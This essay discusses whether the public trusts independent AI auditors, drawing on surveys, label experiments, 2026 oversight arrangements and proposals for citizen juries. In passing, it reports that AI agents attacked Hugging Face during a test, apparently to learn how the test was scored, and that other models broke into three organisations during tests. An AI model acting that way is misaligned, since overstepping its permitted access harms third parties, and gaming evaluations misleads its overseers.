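Some evidence suggests that people do judge audits by their procedure. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 Americans on audits of election results. How officials conducted an audit affected people's confidence much more than what it found, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. This is encouraging for anyone who designs a good procedure, but people who attend mainly to the procedure may overlook a finding that ought to worry them.

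### Do people separate the assessor from the developer?

Polls suggest that many people who distrust AI developers still want independent safety standards. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies meet such standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. Since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, at least 60 per cent must have both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards. British opinion looks similar. TechRound reports polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89 per cent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

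In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72 per cent of Americans said that independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48 per cent chose the government and 37 per cent chose the companies themselves (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Many chose more than one tester. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies (*Advanced AI Survey Analysis*, 2025). The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but more of Gallup's respondents also chose experts and government than companies.

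But people can want an auditor without believing what the auditor finds. Someone who distrusts the company may also distrust the auditor, particularly one who finds nothing wrong. Months of warnings may even have made some people doubt that safety testing works at all.

A June 2026 survey of 1,690 Americans comes closest to showing this gap. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 per cent supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. The survey also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. The two were in dispute over a new model at the time, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Thirty per cent chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. At least 45 per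 cent must therefore have supported independent review without having an opinion on whether the government or Anthropic was the better judge.

A RAND survey of 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 found much the same. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78 per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. Asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this answer as having no opinion, though some respondents may have meant that they trusted none of the options. Among those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked a partnership between countries or between government and business. The question was about running AI systems, so the answers are weak evidence of whom people would trust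 to inspect them.

### Experiments on auditors and labels

In one survey experiment with 3,002 people, companies gained more from having outsiders audit their AI than from auditing it themselves. In an online experiment on who should certify AI, consumers approved most of the government, followed by non-profit bodies and then commercial ones. But Gallup's respondents preferred independent experts to the government, so the order seems to depend on the country, the wording or the kind of AI.

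A certification label tells consumers that a product has passed an audit. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 302 Swiss adults. Each participant rated their trust in two AI systems, one for an important decision, such as a medical diagnosis, and one for a minor decision, such as planning a route. After learning about the label, they rated both systems again on the understanding that both had earned it. Trust rose from 49 to 58 points out of 100 in the system for the important decision, and from 67 to 73 in the system for the minor one.

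No group rated the systems twice without the label, so some of the rise could come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The foundation behind the label paid a small part of the costs, though Scharowski and colleagues say it had no role in the research.

Participants also strongly preferred to have outsiders award the label. Forty-nine per cent named the government, 37 per cent named non-governmental organisations, and only 5 per cent named a company.

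The extra trust may not have been warranted. Only 55 per cent of participants thought the label dealt with their concerns about AI. One of its four criteria was "fair user interaction", and only two of the 12 people the researchers interviewed beforehand understood this as the label's designers did. The label did not cover accuracy, and some interviewees feared it would encourage "blind trust". Everyone in the survey saw the same label, so the results do not show whether a label with no substance would have raised trust just as much. People also cannot identify a bad system by its lack of a voluntary label, because a product without one may have failed the audit or never been audited.

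*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports later interviews about AI labels in which one interviewee clearly distinguished trust in the label from trust in the product, but most gave reasons for trust without specifying which they meant. A researcher who asks only "do you trust this certified system?" will likewise be unable to tell which one the answers refer to.

None of these studies tested whether people believed an assessor's actual findings. They show that the public wants outside checks and prefers some assessors to others, but not that people would accept findings they disliked.

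### The arrangements of 2026

Several outside checks on AI companies began or were planned in 2026. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Under that month's voluntary White House accord, companies are to hire outside auditors. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, and Redwood Research, another outside group, also reported on it.

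METR (2026) concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how their test was scored. Laypeople have to take METR's word for this, but METR had no part in building the agents.

The table below shows how these checks do on the five questions, with Anthropic's redacted risk report on its own systems for comparison. A dash means the accounts above are inconclusive on that point.

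| Arrangement | Who pays? | Access | Bad findings published? | Power to stop a release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own risk report | Anthropic | From inside | In part, with redactions | Anthropic decides | — |
| Embedded evaluators | — | From inside | — | — | Too new |
| Auditors under the accord | The companies, which hire them | — | — | No legal power | Too new |
| Outside reports on the July attack | — | — | Yes | None, since they came afterwards | METR has published earlier tests |

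The embedded evaluators look strongest on access, which outsiders usually lack, but that access is of little use to the public if they can't publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI could answer most of the open questions by publishing the evaluators' contracts. If the contracts let evaluators report a serious problem without the company's permission, people would have a good reason to find their silence reassuring; otherwise, people could infer very little from it.

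The accord is weaker because the companies choose their own auditors and the law doesn't oblige them to do anything. An auditor could still earn trust by publishing something embarrassing about a client in its first year.

Evaluations can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

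Legislation could settle the same questions for every company at once. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct, which would help the public judge an auditor's record. The 2025 version of SB 813, another Californian bill, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and would give developers of certified systems some protection in lawsuits. That protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, so the state would have to be willing to remove bad certifiers.

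### Where citizens could take part

Citizens could first help to decide how much risk is acceptable. A safety case depends on what "unacceptable" means, and Barrett and colleagues say somebody has to define it, for example as more than an X per cent chance of losing over Y billion dollars, or of more than Z deaths per million people. No test can determine X, Y and Z, because they depend on what people are willing to risk and for what benefit.

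A jury could also reasonably find a 0.001 per cent chance of losing $10 trillion much worse than a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion, even though both have an average cost of $100 million, because a country can recover from losing $10 billion.

The jurors would need to know what their limit implied before they voted. If they chose one chance in a million and no assessor could show that a system met it, they would in effect have banned the system, though they might be happy with that.

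In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, a former Meta employee who worked on the company's public forums proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. This division is sensible but slightly too simple, because an expert who decides to test for cyberattacks and not for manipulation of teenagers has made a choice about values. Jurors should therefore be able to question the list of tests as well.

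Citizens could also help choose the assessors. A public body would list qualified candidates, and a jury would ask them the five questions and remove any who answered poorly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a lottery would decide which assessor examined which company. This would prevent developers from hiring several assessors and publishing only the most favorable report, and it would remove assessors' incentive to please a client. The main difficulty is that there may be few qualified candidates, and many of them will have worked for the companies.

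Lastly, a jury could review published findings. It would hear from the assessor and from a challenger whose job was to find defeaters, and would check whether each serious doubt had been answered. Jurors would be better at judging some doubts than others. How long a new cyberattack can go unnoticed is a question for specialists, but a nurse or a retired engineer may judge as well as a computer scientist whether a manager under pressure would really switch off a profitable system within a day. If a report had redactions, someone independent who had read the full version could tell the jury whether the redactions hid bad news.

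### Objections

Citizens can't judge technical evidence, which is a strong reason not to let a jury decide whether a model can build a botnet. It is a weaker reason to keep citizens out of other decisions, because the people who currently make them often can't judge the evidence either. Barrett and colleagues wrote their communication advice for executives with limited technical backgrounds. They also cite a workshop where British regulators said they were short of technical experts, and a finding that less than 1 per cent of new American AI PhDs go to work for the government. Jurors would rely on specialists, as ministers do, but they wouldn't have an election to win or a company to run.

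A jury could also make a company look more legitimate than it deserves, because the company could advertise a favourable verdict and ignore an unfavourable one. Many people already doubt AI companies' motives. In the Verasight survey, 43 per cent thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly for the companies' benefit, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public.

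Jurors can refuse to endorse a plan, as South Australia's did when they rejected the nuclear waste plan. But a refusal only helps if people hear about it, so a public body should commission the jury and announce in advance when it will publish the verdict. Jurors should also be free to say that the evidence is too weak for any verdict, because a choice between "safe" and "safe with conditions" would produce an endorsement every time. It would be better not to hold a jury if the company insists on controlling the question or the publicity.

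Speed is the hardest problem. A citizens' assembly typically takes about 11 months, while Amodei considers a six-week delay to one model "very substantial", so no assembly could approve every release. But an assembly could set an acceptable level of risk and review it every year or two, because that level doesn't have to change with each new model. A jury could appoint assessors for a fixed term. A jury could also review one set of findings in about four days, the length of an ordinary citizens' jury, although organisers would have to recruit the jurors before the report was ready.

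Citizens would have no useful role during an emergency. If a system has made a new kind of attack possible and the developer has promised to shut the system down within seven days, someone with the authority to do that has to act at once. A jury could ask afterwards how long the shutdown actually took.
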